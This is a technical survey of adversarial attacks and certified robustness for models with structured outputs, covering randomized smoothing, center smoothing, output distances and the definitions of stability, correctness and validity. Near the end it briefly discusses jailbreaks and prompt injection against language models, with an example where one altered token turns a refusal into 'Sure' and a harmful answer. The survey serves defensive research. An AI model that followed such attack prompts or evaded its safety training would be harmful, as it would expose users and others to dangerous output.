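# Adversarial Attacks and Certified Guarantees for Models Whose Outputs Are Sets, Images or Text

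## How are attacks and guarantees defined when the output is a single label?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to the model's input, usually a small one, that makes the output wrong. Most research on these attacks concerns classifiers, which return one label per input, such as "cat" or "spam". An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, and a certificate is a proof that no input change available to the attacker can alter the label. Many other models return structured outputs, which have many parts or many acceptable forms. Examples include a mask that gives every pixel a class, a list of boxes around the objects in a scene, a restored image, and a passage of text. Almost any change to the input changes something in a structured output, so someone has to decide which changes matter. The definitions that researchers use for structured outputs,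 and much of the mathematics, extend the ones for labels.

### Attacks on a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They posed the attack as an optimization problem: given an image x and a wrong label l, find the smallest perturbation r, measured by its Euclidean length, such that the classifier assigns l to x + r and every pixel value stays in the legal range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the solution with a standard numerical optimizer. For every network and every image they tried, they found an altered image that the network misclassified but a person could hardly tell from the original.

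Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy far less than deliberately chosen perturbations do. On handwritten digits, chosen perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) therefore defines adversarial perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case".

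*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines "small" by attaching to each input a perturbation set, which contains all the alterations the attacker may use. An attack is a search through that set for the alteration that most worsens the model's prediction. The usual choice of set is a ball, for example every image within Euclidean distance ε of the original. With ε = 1, the attacker can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

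The ball stands in for the requirement that the changed picture still show the same thing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that swapping a photo of a cat for a photo of a dog changes the label but is not an attack. They treat robustness inside the ball as necessary but not sufficient for real security. A slightly rotated image of a cat still shows the same cat, but it usually lies far outside the ball.

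### Surviving attacks and holding a certificate

A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust. Mądry and his coauthors trained networks on the worst perturbations they could find with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the model's error and then moves the result back into the perturbation set. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their digit classifier was more than 89% accurate, and their classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, was 46% accurate. Both figures are upper limits on the true robustness, since a stronger attack could lower them.

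Better searches have often found adversarial examples that earlier ones missed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking the gradients that an attacker follows. The masking did not remove the adversarial examples, and the paper introduced attacks that got around it.

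A certificate proves that no perturbation in a given set can change the label, including perturbations that no known attack would find. The certified radius is the largest perturbation size for which the proof holds. One way to get a proof is to build a network whose output can move at most K times as far as its input moves. If the network's score lies a distance m from the point where the label flips, no perturbation shorter than m/K can flip it. This check takes a single run of the network and is deterministic, but the bound on K tends to become very loose as layers are added. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) kept the bound tight in a network with two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network classified 41.0% of unperturbed test images correctly and certified the correct label at radius 1 for 22.4%.

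That figure is the network's certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and also certifies at the stated radius. The label has to be checked separately because a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and the present label may be wrong. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that returns the same label with probability 0.75 whatever the input, so it certifies everything but is useless. They also point out that an image which an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for its wrong label. Researchers can rule out these cases because they have the true labels of their test images, but the operator of a deployed system usually doesn't have the true labels of its inputs.

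### Randomized smoothing

The other main route to a certificate is randomized smoothing, and much of the work on structured outputs builds on it. It makes use of the fact that networks tolerate heavy random noise much better than tiny chosen changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the version that later authors extend. It wraps an existing classifier, the base classifier, in the following procedure:

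1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every copy.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy and count the labels. The most common label is the answer of the new, "smoothed" classifier.
3. From the counts, compute a lower bound p on the probability that the base classifier gives this label under noise.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain, that is, give no answer.

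Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Cohen et al. used 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the label and 100,000 new ones to estimate p, because reusing the first 100 would bias the estimate upward.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that label is at least about 0.90. Multiplying Φ⁻¹(0.9), which is about 1.28, by σ gives a radius of 0.64. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below 0.64 can change the smoothed classifier's answer, which rules out, for instance, any attack that shifts a thousand pixels by 5 levels each. The base classifier is no more robust than before, and a tiny perturbation may still change its answer on a single image, but that answer is now only one of the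 thousands that the smoothed classifier counts.

The proof rests on a picture of overlapping clouds. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x. An attacker who moves x by a perturbation of length ε moves the whole cloud by ε, and when ε is small compared with σ the old and new clouds mostly coincide. How many votes can "cat" lose in the move? Cohen and his coauthors looked for the worst base classifier that is consistent with a vote share of p at x. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, the worst one splits the space of inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. For that classifier the vote share after the move is exactly

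Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

and every other classifier that starts from p keeps at least as much. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves "cat" with at least 75% of the votes. At 0.64 the floor reaches one half, which is where the radius comes from. At length 1 it has fallen to 24%. Nobody can improve the radius without further knowledge of the base classifier, because the flat-boundary classifier really does lose its majority just beyond it.

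This argument uses only the set of inputs on which the base model's output is "cat" and the probability that a noisy copy lands in that set. Any yes-or-no question about the output defines such a set, so the argument also covers whether a particular pixel is marked as road, whether a mask overlaps a reference mask by at least 80%, or whether a text is harmful. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) states the bound for any function of the input that takes the values 0 and 1, and applies it to whether an output falls within a given distance of a central one. If the answer is "yes" for a share p of the noisy copies, then after any perturbation of length up to ε it is still "yes" for at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). This holds for a model of any size or architecture. But the guarantee concerns the share of "yes" answers under noise, so it protects a user only if the deployed system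 acts on many noisy runs rather than one run on the raw input.

### What sampling costs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so every smoothing certificate has a small probability α of being wrong. Cohen and his coauthors set α to 0.001, so for each input there is at most a one in a thousand chance that the random noise samples produce a radius that is too large.

The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the best lower bound on p is α^(1/n). At α = 0.001, the maximum radius is 1.5σ with 100 copies, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000, so the last tenfold increase in computation adds only 0.6σ. In 2019, a single ImageNet certificate with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on one graphics card.

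A larger σ raises the cap, but it also buries the image in more noise. More recent results on ImageNet show the trade clearly. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report figures for a smoothed classifier that first cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise:

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
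|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

The zero in the first row comes from the sampling cap, which limits certificates to a radius of about 1.6 with 10,000 copies and σ = 0.5, however stable the classifier is. The 2019 smoothed classifiers certified 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1, so cleaning the copies and using stronger networks has helped a good deal. The 52.4% at radius 1 is also more than twice what the deterministic network of Hu and colleagues certifies. The systems also differ in their components and training, so the kind of proof probably accounts for only part of that gap.

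Sun and his coauthors choose σ separately for each input. They give a computer-checked proof that the certificate stays valid if the chosen σ is the same throughout the certified region. A second round of smoothing has to certify that choice, and the two failure probabilities add up, though this hardly matters with only two certificates.

Abstention can leave the user without an answer even when the certificate holds. When Cohen and his coauthors asked only for a label and no radius, at σ = 0.25, their ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of unattacked images with 100 noisy copies of each and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make the system abstain at a high rate by pushing the vote close to an even split. The certificate remains true because the label of the idealized smoothed classifier never changes. This may be harmless in a photo archive,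 which can leave a picture unlabelled, but a moving car still has to act.

### Outputs that are too varied to be labels

These definitions extend to structured outputs if we treat each distinct output as a label. The resulting guarantee is sound but nearly always vacuous.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model writing up to L tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of size T has about T^L classes, and that smoothing then becomes "essentially useless". With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a limit of 20 tokens, there are roughly 10^94 possible answers. Smoothing fails because the votes are split among different wordings; the number of classes does not itself enter the formula for the radius. "A cat sits on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat" count as different answers, so no single wording gets close to half of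 the votes, and the procedure abstains. One of the paper's remedies is to group answers by meaning before counting the votes.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers treating a whole segmentation mask as one label, so that a change in any pixel produces a different label. If each pixel in a 100,000-pixel mask kept its class in 99.999% of noisy copies of the image, and pixels erred independently, the complete mask would be unchanged in only 37% of the copies, short of a majority. Real pixels tend to err together, which raises that percentage, but pixels on the border between two objects keep their class much less often than 99.999% of the time.

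Certifying each pixel separately and then requiring all the certificates to hold at once does not give a useful guarantee for the whole mask. The least stable pixel sets the radius for the mask, and one abstention voids the guarantee. The failure probabilities also add up. At α = 0.001 per pixel, the bound on the total failure probability reaches 1 with a thousand pixels, so it guarantees nothing. Using a smaller α for each pixel restores the guarantee in principle, but the procedure then needs many more noisy copies to avoid abstaining.

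So a definition for structured outputs has to accept some changes and reject others. Anyone who writes one makes three choices that a single label makes by default:

- What to compare the perturbed output with. It could be the clean output (what the model returns on the unperturbed input), the right answer, or a list of outputs that must never appear.
- How to measure difference. Two labels are either equal or unequal, but two masks can overlap by 60% or by 99%, and two sentences can share a meaning and hardly a word.
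- How much difference counts. For a label, any change does. A mask whose road edge has moved by one pixel has also changed, and few people would call that a successful attack. If the same mask loses a pedestrian, the number of altered pixels may be just as small.

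## What should the perturbed output be compared with?

The clean output is the easiest thing to compare a perturbed output with, because whoever runs the test always has it. The right answer is harder to get, and a list of forbidden outputs requires someone to decide what counts as harm. Each choice gives a different guarantee. Write f for the model, x for the original input, B(x) for the perturbation set around it, and D for an output distance, a number that measures how different two outputs are. Each guarantee has to hold for every altered input x′ in B(x):

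- Stability: D(f(x′), f(x)) ≤ δ. The output stays within a tolerance δ of the clean output.
- Correctness: D(f(x′), y(x′)) ≤ δ, where y(x′) is the right answer for the altered input. If several answers are right, the nearest one counts.
- Validity: f(x′) ∉ F, where F is the set of forbidden outputs.

None of these implies another. Take a chatbot, and set δ to 0, so that any change of wording breaks stability:

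| What the chatbot does when a user rewords a request | Stable | Correct | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request with the same sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Gives the same accurate instructions for making a nerve agent | yes | yes | no |
| Replies "Paris" to one wording and "It's Paris" to another | no | yes | yes |

Even two of the properties together do not guarantee the third. The chatbot that always refuses is a constant model. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) proves that a constant classifier has no adversarial examples. An adversarial example has to turn a right answer into a wrong one while the true answer does not change, and a constant classifier always gives the same answer. A less extreme case is a road-scene model that misses the same pedestrian in every version of an image.

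The "Paris" example depends on the choice of D. If D measured difference in meaning, as it does in some criteria for attacks on text models, the distance between the two replies would be zero. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the distinction between stability and validity to single tokens, with an attacker who tampers with the training data.

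### Prediction change, corrupted instance and error region

Research on classifiers has used several reference points under the one name "adversarial example". Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what they compare the new prediction with:

- Prediction change: the attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- Corrupted instance: it succeeds if f(x′) ≠ y(x), the right answer for the original input.
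- Error region: it succeeds if f(x′) ≠ y(x′), the right answer for the altered input.

A prediction change is a failure of stability, and landing in the error region is a failure of correctness. The corrupted-instance definition treats x′ as a damaged copy of x. It suits speech recognition in a noisy room, where the user wants the words the speaker said. No definition in the list corresponds to validity.

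The three definitions agree when the classifier is right about x and the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity". Much of the literature takes both conditions for granted. A certified radius guarantees that the prediction doesn't change within it. Certified accuracy also compares the prediction with the label of the original test image, which makes it a corrupted-instance measure. Neither uses the right answer for the altered image. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) points out that a large part of the work on adversarial examples relies on prediction change, a definition under which the new prediction may well be right.

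A toy problem from Diochnos and colleagues shows how much the definitions can differ. The inputs are random strings of 100 bits, and the true rule answers "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. A classic learning algorithm starts from the strictest rule, which requires all 100 bits to be 1, and drops a requirement whenever a "yes" example violates it. If the true rule involves 20 bits, only about one string in a million is a "yes", so the 7,232 training examples almost never include one and the algorithm keeps the strictest rule. This rule practically always answers "no" and is wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 strings.

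To change that "no", an attacker has to turn every zero in the string into a one, which takes about 50 flips. The classifier's robustness is therefore about 50 bits under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But roughly 10 of the 20 relevant bits are zeros, and flipping only those makes the right answer "yes" while the classifier still answers "no", so its robustness is about 10 bits under the error-region definition.

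Prediction change can also make a good classifier look bad. Suppose the true rule involves only two bits and the classifier has learned it perfectly. No perturbation can make it err, so its error-region robustness is infinite, but an average of 1.25 bit flips is enough to change its prediction.

For structured outputs, the two conditions become matters of degree. If D obeys the triangle inequality, as the Jaccard distance between masks does (one minus the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area), then

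D(f(x′), y(x′)) ≤ D(f(x′), f(x)) + D(f(x), y(x)) + D(y(x), y(x′)).

The error on the altered input is at most the model's instability, plus its error on the clean input, plus the distance the correct answer moved. A stability certificate bounds only the instability. If a predicted mask provably moves by at most 0.10, the mask predicted on the clean input was 0.15 away from the correct mask, and the alteration moved the correct mask by 0.05, then the error is at most 0.30. The correct mask changes whenever an object's outline does, even if every object in the scene keeps its label.

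### When the right answer should move

An attacker can exploit a model that is too stable by altering an image until people see something else in it while the model's answer stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied such attacks in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each digit, their program looked for the most similar image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the perturbation set. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded on 37% of its images and the researcher on 88%.

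The team then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% for this same perturbation set. Consistent with the certificate, the network gave the original label for 96% of the program's 100 images. But its answers matched what people now saw in only 63% of those images, and in 12% of the handmade ones. Although the proof is sound, it guarantees the original label even on images where that label is no longer correct, so the 87% overstates how often the network is right under attack.

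More robust networks did worse on these attacks. On the program's successful images at the 0.4 limit, an undefended network's labels matched people's 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a network that kept 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks of the same size. In a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained, agreement with people's labels fell as the training perturbation grew.

Choosing a smaller radius doesn't fully solve this. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different right answer. A model whose output stays the same beyond this radius must be wrong for some inputs, but if it is stable only up to ε*(x), it may be fooled by larger changes that leave the right answer the same. In one photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple has the same Euclidean size as random noise that nobody would notice. Separating the two kinds of change would require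 a distance under which every image with the same right answer as x is closer to x than any image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because a classifier could use it to copy the label of the nearest known example.

MNIST with a limit of 0.4 is an extreme setting. The researchers chose MNIST because no other image collection had models that were robust to such large changes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with a common and much tighter limit of 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel. A standard set of attacks fooled their best model on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 labelled these images,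 and the team concluded that 727 of them no longer fitted their original labels.

Here the corrupted-instance measure understated the model's robustness. In 39% of the 727 images, most of the people gave the same "wrong" label as the network, because the attack had drawn a recognizable object of another class. Leaving out images that attacks can spoil in this way raised the model's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%. These figures are inexact because the study relied on three labellers from the research team, but it suggests that the right answer can change even within a perturbation set that researchers usually treat as harmless.

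Graphs let researchers measure the effect without human labellers. Gosch and colleagues generated artificial networks of 1,000 nodes in two classes, where nodes mostly link to others of their own class. Since they knew the generating process, they could compute the most likely class of a node after any change to its links. In one setting, adding three links to nodes of the other class changed the right answer for 47% of the nodes tested. Three links is a large change in these networks, where a typical node has only about four. When the attacker could add two more links than the node already had, the figure was 99.4%. The figure was much lower where the nodes' own features already made the class clear.

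Gosch and colleagues use the term "over-robustness" for a prediction that stays the same after the right answer has changed. In one test with a weak attack, it accounted for 30% of the measured robustness of a common type of graph network. A stronger attack reduced the share to 11%, because it found more errors before the right answer changed. A robustness score from a weak attack can thus be too high both because the attack missed errors and because the score includes predictions that should have changed.

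Language models can fail in both directions too. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) gave six leading models of the time coding problems with small edits. Changing a single quantifier altered the task, but only 54% of the generated programs reflected the change. With 90% of the prompt's text removed, the models still passed the original tests in 85% of cases, which suggests that they were reusing a familiar solution. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 hard competition problems so that the usual method might no longer work. Every model did worse on the altered problems, often because it applied the memorized method anyway.

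*perturber* (2026) documents the opposite failure on multiple-choice science questions. A user could have made the edits by accident, the answer options stayed the same, and a separate model judged that the meaning had not changed. Some correct answers still became wrong, which did not show up in average accuracy. A changed answer was an error in that experiment but was required in the coding experiment, so counting changed outputs doesn't separate errors from required changes unless we know how each edit affected the right answer.

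### Outputs that should turn with the input

For some tasks, we know how the right answer changes when the input is transformed, even if we don't know the answer itself. If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. If a drone's camera turns, the path that a model predicts from the footage should turn by the same angle. These tasks are equivariant, which means that y(g•x) = g•y(x) for every transformation g in some group. Here y(x) is the right answer for input x, and g•x means "g applied to x". A group is a set of transformations that we can combine and undo, such as all rotations.

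*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) shows that comparison with the clean output is unsound for these tasks, because even the correct outputs would fail the test. Suppose the force on an atom is an arrow of length 1 pointing north. After the molecule rotates half a turn, the correct arrow points south, at a distance of 2 from the old one. The comparison would therefore rate a model that predicts the correct arrow as badly unstable and one that still predicts north as perfectly stable.

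One might instead rotate the two outputs into the best possible alignment and measure what difference remains. But then a model that turned its arrows by some arbitrary angle would pass as well. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore undo the particular transformation that the attacker applied. A prediction is robust by their definition if

D(f(x), g⁻¹•f(g•x′)) ≤ δ

for every x′ within distance ε of x and every g in the group. The attacker may make a small perturbation and then rotate the result by any angle. The test rotates the output back before comparing it with the clean output.

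An ordinary stability certificate is enough for an equivariant model, because g⁻¹•f(g•x′) equals f(x′) and the formula reduces to D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ. A certificate for small perturbations therefore also covers every rotation of the perturbed inputs. Randomized smoothing preserves equivariance if the noise and the method of combining outputs both respect the symmetry. Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions respects rotational symmetry.

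The test used a network that predicts the forces in small molecules. The average bound on how far the predictions could move was 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's ordinary test error. However, the perturbations were at most 2 femtometres, and an atom is on the order of 100,000 femtometres across, so the guarantee covers every rotation of the molecule but only tiny changes in its shape.

The revised definition still measures stability, because it uses the clean prediction as the reference point. A model that predicts zero force on every atom satisfies the definition with δ = 0, because rotating a zero vector leaves it unchanged. The definition also requires knowing the task's symmetries beforehand. Rotating a microscope image should not change what counts as a cell nucleus, but rotating a handwritten 6 by 180° turns it into a 9.

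### From stability to the absence of harm

Stability implies validity when the clean output is farther than δ from everything in F, because perturbed outputs that all stay within δ of the clean output then cannot be in F. This is only useful if D puts harmful outputs far from harmless ones. A distance that counts word edits can fail to do this, since "Take the tablets" and "Don't take the tablets" differ by one word.

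Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, proves an averaged version for models whose output is a discrete decision, such as a language model that rules on which of two answers is better. Let R be the model's classification robustness, the share of inputs for which no alteration in the perturbation set changes the decision. Let V be its vulnerability, the probability that a random attack on a random input leads to an undesirable decision. Then

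V ≤ 1 − R,

provided that three conditions hold:

1. The model never makes an undesirable decision on an unperturbed input.
2. The attack always stays inside the perturbation set.
3. An undesirable decision after an attack always differs from the clean decision. This follows from the first condition.

If the model makes no undesirable decisions on unperturbed inputs, an attack can produce one only by changing the decision. Such a change is possible on a share 1 − R of inputs, so attacks lead to undesirable decisions on at most that share. If the model already makes undesirable decisions on a share β of unperturbed inputs, the bound becomes β + 1 − R. With R = 0.90 and β = 0.02, attacks lead to an undesirable decision on at most 12% of inputs.

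The bound may be very loose. If small edits can change a model's answer on 95% of inputs, but only ever from one harmless answer to another, the model's vulnerability is zero while the bound allows 95%. For free text, almost any edit changes some word of the reply, so R would be close to zero and the bound nearly vacuous.

The second condition excludes the attacks that people worry about most with language models. Prompt injection, which plants instructions in text the model reads, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, are not small perturbations of an ordinary request. For these, Maloyan proposes a curve fitted to observed attacks, which he says is an empirical estimate with no guarantee.

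According to the thesis, extending the bound to models that generate text is an open problem. Its stability measure for such models holds the clean response fixed. At each position in that response, it compares the model's next-token probabilities under the original and altered prompts, then averages the differences over the whole response. A small average does not rule out harm. Suppose the clean response is a 200-token refusal, and the altered prompt changes only the model's prediction for the first token, from "I" to "Sure". With the refusal held fixed, the two sets of probabilities differ completely at the first token and hardly at all afterwards, so the average difference is about 1/200 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the model generates its own response to the altered prompt, it starts with "Sure" and may go on to give the harmful answer in full.

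## How can a distance between outputs be turned into a guarantee?

Center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein introduced in 2021, turns the smoothing bound for yes-or-no questions into a stability guarantee. It checks whether each noisy output lies within a distance R of a central one, and uses the results to bound how far an attack can move the whole output. It requires only running the model and measuring the distance between two outputs, so the same procedure works for boxes, masks and images.

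### The smallest ball that holds half of the outputs

Running a model on noisy copies of an input hardly ever gives exactly the same mask or image twice, so center smoothing uses distances between outputs instead of a vote. The smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, where the ball of radius r around an output z is the set of all outputs within distance r of z. A few outputs far outside this ball do no harm, because moving them even further away does not change the centre.

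Let c be the centre for the original input x, and c′ the centre for an altered input x′. Suppose we have found a radius R so large that the ball of radius R around c holds more than half of the outputs on noisy copies of x′, whichever x′ the attacker picks. Then c and c′ are at most 2R apart:

1. The ball of radius R around c holds more than half of the outputs at x′.
2. By definition, c′ is the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of those same outputs. Call its radius r′.
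3. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some output y lies in both balls. Going from c to c′ by way of y covers a distance of at most R + r′.
4. The ball around c also holds half of the outputs at x′, and r′ is the smallest radius with which any ball can do so. Hence r′ ≤ R, and D(c, c′) ≤ 2R.

The smoothing bound determines how large R must be. Let p be the share of the outputs at x that lie within R of c. For more than half of the outputs to stay within R of c after a perturbation of length ε, p must exceed Φ(ε/σ), which is 84.1% when ε = σ and 97.7% when ε = 2σ. If 84.1% of a face detector's noisy boxes lie within a Jaccard distance of 0.05 of the central box, no perturbation shorter than σ can move the central box by more than 0.10.

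### The version that a computer can run

Finding the smallest ball exactly is computationally intractable for a general distance (the problem is NP-complete), and the true shares are unknown. Kumar and Goldstein therefore use the following procedure:

1. Run the model on n noisy copies of the input. The default is 10,000.
2. Pick the output whose median distance to all the others is smallest. This output serves as the centre, and a ball with that median distance as its radius holds half of the sample.
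3. Draw n new noisy copies and check that the ball holds nearly half of their outputs as well. With the default settings, the system abstains if the share is below 46.7%.
4. To certify the result, draw m further noisy copies and measure how far each output lies from the centre. Let R̂ be a high quantile of these distances.
5. Report 3R̂ as the certified bound.

The factor rises from 2 to 3 because step 2 considers only outputs that the model produced as centres. Suppose the true smallest ball has radius r. Any two outputs in it are at most 2r apart, since each is within r of the centre. A ball of radius 2r around any one of them therefore covers all the others, so the procedure never returns a radius larger than 2r. In the proof, the ball around c′ may now have a radius of up to 2R̂ rather than R̂, so the two centres are at most R̂ + 2R̂ = 3R̂ apart.

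Restricting the choice in this way also has the practical advantage that the returned centre is always one of the model's own outputs, whereas an exact centre might be a blend that no run produced.

The total failure probability of 1% is split evenly between the risk that R̂ is too small and the risk that sampling at the altered input yields a poor centre. The second risk recurs each time the system processes an altered input, so an attacker who makes thousands of attempts could in principle get a poor centre on at least one of them.

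### How high a quantile?

Sampling error forces two safety margins. The approximate ball at x′ may hold slightly less than half of the outputs, so the ball around c has to hold slightly more than half, by a margin Δ. The share of outputs that must lie within R̂ of the centre is then

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε/σ).

The measured quantile also has to exceed p by enough to allow for having only m samples:

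q = p + √(ln(1/α₂) / 2m),

where α₂ is the probability that R̂ comes out too small. With Δ = 0.05 and α₂ = 0.005, the requirements are:

| Perturbation length | True share needed | Quantile with 10,000 samples | Quantile with 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 87.0% | 88.6% | 87.1% |
| 1.5σ | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.0% |
| 2σ | 98.3% | 99.95% | 98.5% |
| 2.5σ | 99.6% | impossible | 99.7% |

At 1σ, the procedure can ignore more than 1,100 of the 10,000 distances. At 2σ it can ignore only about four, so a few extreme outputs determine the bound. If a face detector finds no face in six of the 10,000 noisy copies, those outputs are at the maximum distance of 1 from the centre, so R̂ is 1 and the certificate guarantees nothing.

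With 10,000 samples, the required quantile exceeds 100% just above 2.01σ, so larger perturbations cannot be certified. A million samples raise the limit to about 2.8σ. The limit comes partly from the inequality used to derive q, which is loose near 100%. The exact binomial bound, which gives smoothed classifiers their cap of α^(1/n), would raise the limit for 10,000 samples to about 3.1σ.

For a given perturbation size ε, a larger σ lowers the quantile but spreads the outputs more widely. In Kumar and Goldstein's experiments, the wider spread had the stronger effect. Bounds were tighter at ε = 2σ than at ε = σ, despite the higher quantile, because the noise was half as strong.

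### Which distances qualify

The proof requires the distance to be symmetric, so that D(a, b) = D(b, a), and to obey the triangle inequality, D(a, c) ≤ D(a, b) + D(b, c). A metric, such as the Jaccard distance, has both properties and is zero only when the two outputs are identical. Center smoothing works equally well with a pseudometric, which has both properties but may also be zero for outputs that differ.

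Total variation distance is a pseudometric on images. The total variation of an image x is the sum of the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels,

TV(x) = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all neighbouring pairs i, j,

and the distance between two images is the total variation of their difference, TV(I₁ − I₂). If every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount, the difference image is flat and the distance is zero. A certificate in this distance therefore allows an attacker to brighten or darken the whole picture.

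People notice some changes in an image much more than others, and pixel-by-pixel distances largely miss this. Blurring a photograph, for instance, changes its appearance a lot but moves it only a short Euclidean distance. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 human judgments, mostly on which of two distorted image patches looked closer to an original. Distances between the internal activations of image-recognition networks agreed with these judgments much better than the classic measures did. The distance that came out of this work is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. The survey *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) writes it out layer by layer, in essence as

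LPIPS(I₁, I₂) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₛ ‖aₗ ⊙ (Fₗₛ(I₁) − Fₗₛ(I₂))‖².

Fₗₛ(I) is the list of normalized activations that image I produces in layer l at position s. Nₗ is the number of positions in that layer, and aₗ contains a weight for each channel (each kind of feature the layer detects). Attackers can exploit the network used to compute such a distance, which matters when the output is an image.

LPIPS breaks the triangle inequality because it adds up squares. Take the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the two steps by way of 1 add up to only 2. Squared distances do obey a relaxed triangle inequality,

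D(a, c) ≤ γ (D(a, b) + D(b, c)),

with γ = 2. Each use of the inequality in the proof now costs a factor of 2. The sampled centre may lie up to 2(r + r) = 4r from other outputs in the smallest ball, and the last step gives 2(4R̂ + R̂) = 10R̂.

The factor of ten can be reduced to nine. The square root of LPIPS is a Euclidean distance between weighted activations, so it obeys the triangle inequality exactly. Applying the 3R̂ argument to this square root and squaring the result gives 9R̂ from the same samples.

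Comparing 10,000 large images in pairs takes too much memory and time, so Kumar and Goldstein draw about 30 candidate centres and compare each with the rest of the sample in batches. Each candidate has at least an even chance of lying in the smallest ball, so the chance that all 30 lie outside it is below one in a billion.

Schuchardt and colleagues note that the ball argument also works with smoothing schemes other than Gaussian smoothing, including one that protects image-reconstruction models against an attacker who replaces a patch of the input.

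### What center smoothing certified in practice

Kumar and Goldstein tested three kinds of output. For each setting, they certified fifty random test examples and reported the median bound. Certification took one to three minutes per example on a single graphics card.

The first model was MTCNN, an existing face detector, tested on photographs of celebrities with perturbations of Euclidean length 0.1 to 0.5. When the perturbation was twice the noise level, the median bound on the Jaccard distance stayed below 0.2, so for the median photograph the attacked box had to overlap the clean one by at least 80%. The bound is three times R̂, so all but a few of the 10,000 noisy boxes must have overlapped the central box by at least 93%. The bound also rules out the detector missing the face, because a missing box counts as zero overlap. Up to half of the test photographs may have had a weaker guarantee.

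The second model was BigGAN, which generates pictures from a list of 128 numbers. The attacker could add a vector of length at most 0.05 to that list, and LPIPS measured the change in the picture. The bound rose faster with the size of the perturbation than in the other experiments. Kumar and Goldstein attribute this faster rise to the factor of 10.

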